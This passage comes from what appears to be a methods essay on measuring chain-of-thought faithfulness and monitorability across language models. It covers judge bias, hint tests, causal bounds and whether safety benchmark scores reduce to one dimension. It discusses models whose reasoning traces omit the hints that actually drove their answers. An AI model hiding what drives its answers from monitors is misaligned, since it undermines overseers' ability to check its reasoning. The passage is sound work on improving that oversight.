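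In the item response model described earlier, the log-odds of a yes are *b* + *w* × position on the continuum. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, distinguish two ways groups can differ on an item. A uniform difference changes *b*. If *b* is 1 for E and 0 for F, the judge passes 73 per cent of E's traces at the middle of the scale and 50 per cent of F's, so E looks more faithful even when the two are equally faithful. A non-uniform difference changes *w*. With *b* at 0 and *w* at 1, traces one unit below the middle pass 27 per cent of the time and traces one unit above it pass 73 per cent of the time. If *w* is only 0.2 for F, its traces at those positions pass 45 and 55 per cent of the time, and the judge can barely tell F's faithful traces from its unfaithful ones.

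The problem is the same if traces come in kinds. Suppose half of each model's traces are faithful, and the judge passes 90 per cent of E's faithful traces, 70 per cent of F's, and 10 per cent of the unfaithful traces from either. E scores 50 per cent and F scores 40. A researcher who knows these error rates can correct for them:

share of faithful traces = (pass rate − pass rate of unfaithful traces) ÷ (pass rate of faithful traces − pass rate of unfaithful traces)

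This gives 50 per cent for both models, but people must label a sample from each model. A single accuracy figure for the judge is not enough. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the main judge agreed with human annotators on 80 of 100 traces, but it identified only 31 per cent of the traces that they thought credited the hint. The published figures imply that there were only about 16 such traces across all the models, far too few to show whether the judge was equally poor on each model.

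### How to test for invariance

The usual test matches cases from two groups on the latent variable, then looks for items on which the matched cases still differ. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied this test to the results of 81 models on 398 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark that scores whether models refuse harmful requests. They sorted the models into three bands by overall tendency to refuse and compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's within each band. On 13 requests, the two developers' models differed by more than chance would explain.

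An overall difference between groups does not violate invariance. Closed models averaged 0.776 on HarmBench and open-weight models averaged 0.507, but the researchers found no request that worked differently for the two groups after they matched the models.

They then matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on separate scores for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. Only one of the 13 differences remained. This suggests the single score had mixed several behaviours, although Stewart and colleagues warn that matching on the narrower scores could also have removed real differences between the developers. The groups were also small, with 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

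To compare faithfulness, a researcher could match traces from models E and F by their total score across several indicators. If the matched traces do equally well when the researcher truncates them or inserts mistakes, but the judge passes fewer of F's, the judge probably penalizes F's style.

The test fails when a difference affects every indicator. In the item response model, lowering *b* by *w* × *d* on every indicator has the same effect as moving the whole group down the scale by *d*. A researcher therefore needs anchors, which are indicators known to work the same way in both groups. Wallin and Huang avoid needing known anchors by assuming that only a few indicators differ, but they caution that their method cannot reliably separate the two explanations when most indicators differ. Dependence measures are natural candidates for anchors because they record changes in the answer rather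 than how the trace reads. An anchor must also measure the same property as the other indicators, and it is doubtful that dependence and acknowledgement reflect the same property.

A more direct test of style would be to take traces that clearly credit a hint, rewrite them in each model's style without changing their content, and check whether the judge's verdicts change. Adding more prompts would not help, since the judge would have the same bias on those too. *Ask Which, Not How Good* makes this point about any judge that favours some systems over others, and recommends adding judges instead. Researchers can also control for length, which is another part of style. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the monitorability of two models at similar output lengths because longer outputs are often easier to monitor.

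Young found that model rankings change between classifiers. We would expect this if invariance failed, but it could also happen because the classifiers measure different things.

### Hints that work on different questions

A hint test scores only the answers that the hint changed, and these differ between models. In Young's study, hints changed 20.2 per cent of MiniMax-M2.5's answers and 44.6 per cent of Qwen3.5-27B's. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports a wider range. On one set of 500 science questions, the professor's opinion changed 292 of Gemma 3 4B's answers and 54 of Llama-3.2-3B's, and a pattern of black squares changed six of Llama-3.3-70B's.

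A model that rarely follows hints may follow them only on the questions that are hardest for it. If traces are vaguer on hard questions, that model will look less faithful than one that follows hints more often, even if both would write equally vague traces on the same questions. The mix of hints can also produce different overall rates for models that acknowledge each type of hint equally often. Suppose two models each acknowledge 50 per cent of the professor hints they follow and 80 per cent of the grader hints. If one follows 300 professor hints and 100 grader hints, and the other follows 100 and 300, their overall rates are 57.5 and 72.5 per cent. Giving each type equal weight would put both at 65 per cent.

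Accuracy also affects which questions the test includes, because a model that already chose the hinted answer cannot switch to it. Young picked the hinted option at random from the three wrong ones, so a model should already have chosen it on about a third of the questions it gets wrong. By that calculation, the test excludes about 11 per cent of questions for OLMo-3-7B, the least accurate model, and 3 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most accurate.

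Models can also differ in how often they switch to the hinted answer by chance. Suppose two models each follow 100 hints and acknowledge 90 of them. If one also switches by chance 10 times and the other 50 times, never mentioning the hint in those cases, their acknowledgement rates across all switches are 82 and 60 per cent.

Comparing models only on questions where the hint changed both models' answers removes some of these differences, but may leave few cases. If MiniMax's and Qwen's susceptibility to hints were unrelated, a hint would change both models' answers only about 9 per cent of the time. The remaining questions would also be unusual, because hints easily change both models' answers on them.

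Repeated sampling allows a better rule for choosing cases. Macar had a model answer each question 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without, and kept the questions where the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) keeps only interventions that change the output in at least 5 per cent of instances. Cut-offs like these tend to select cases where chance exaggerated the effect, so *Beam Model Technical Report* selects cases with one set of samples and scores them with a new set.

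Even then, nobody can observe whether a hint caused a particular answer, because that depends on what the model would have answered without it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) therefore bounds the share of answers that hints caused. Suppose a model picks B 10 per cent of the time without a hint and 40 per cent with one. The hint must have caused at least 30 of those 40 points, or 75 per cent of the hinted B answers. It could have caused all of them if it also pushed the model away from B whenever the model would have chosen B without it.

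*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the lower bound to adjust its scores. It divides the share of successful answers that a monitor attributes to the hint by the minimum share that the hint caused, and caps the result at 1. If the monitor attributes 60 per cent of the B answers in the example to the hint, the adjusted score is 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80.

Suppose a second model picks B 30 per cent of the time without the hint and 40 per cent with it, and the monitor attributes 20 per cent of its B answers to the hint. The hint caused at least 25 per cent of them, so this model also scores 0.80. But if the hint caused all of the B answers for both models, the first should score 0.60 and the second 0.20. The adjusted scores are equal only because the adjustment assumes that the hint caused the minimum possible share of each model's B answers.

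### One faithfulness score or several?

Before ranking models on a single score, researchers should check that its components are positively correlated across models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this for AI safety in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, none of which measures reasoning faithfulness. They then fitted an item response model to each benchmark and examined how the resulting scores were related across the 134 models with complete data.

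A single factor explained 47 per cent of the variance and fitted poorly. Three factors explained 77 per cent, and the researchers labelled them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some statistical criteria indicated two factors and others three, so the researchers treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

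Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A model can raise its HarmBench score by refusing more of everything, and averaging the two scores partly cancels out what they measure. Stewart and colleagues also found more than one dimension within HarmBench. Requests for copyrighted text stood apart from the rest, probably because a model's responses to them depend on what it has memorised as well as how willing it is to refuse.

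A single faithfulness score could hide the same sort of conflict. If one model scores 80 on acknowledgement and 20 on dependence, and another scores 20 and 80, both average 50. Researchers should report the measures separately until someone shows that they are correlated across traces as well as across models.

### What to compare

The right comparison depends on how faithfulness varies.

| Structure | What to compare |
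|---|---|
| Two kinds of trace | The share of each model's traces in each kind, corrected for the judge's errors on that model |
| A continuum | Each model's average and spread, and the share of its traces above each cut-off |
| Two kinds that vary inside | The share in each kind and the average within it |
| Different structures in different models or tasks | The whole distribution, one task at a time |

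The last row is the safest choice while the structure remains unknown, because a researcher can calculate averages and shares from a distribution but not the distribution from them. The distribution also allows comparisons like the one between A and B. Only B's prompts come in two kinds, so it makes little sense to ask which model has more "silent prompts", but a researcher can still ask how often someone who reads one trace, or five, would miss the hint.

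Separate results for each task matter even when two models have almost the same overall score. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two models whose totals on BIG-Bench Hard differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761. One is better at putting adjectives in the right order and the other at a type of logic puzzle. If faithfulness were also reported by task, users could weight each task by how often they expect to need it and how much harm a misleading trace would do.
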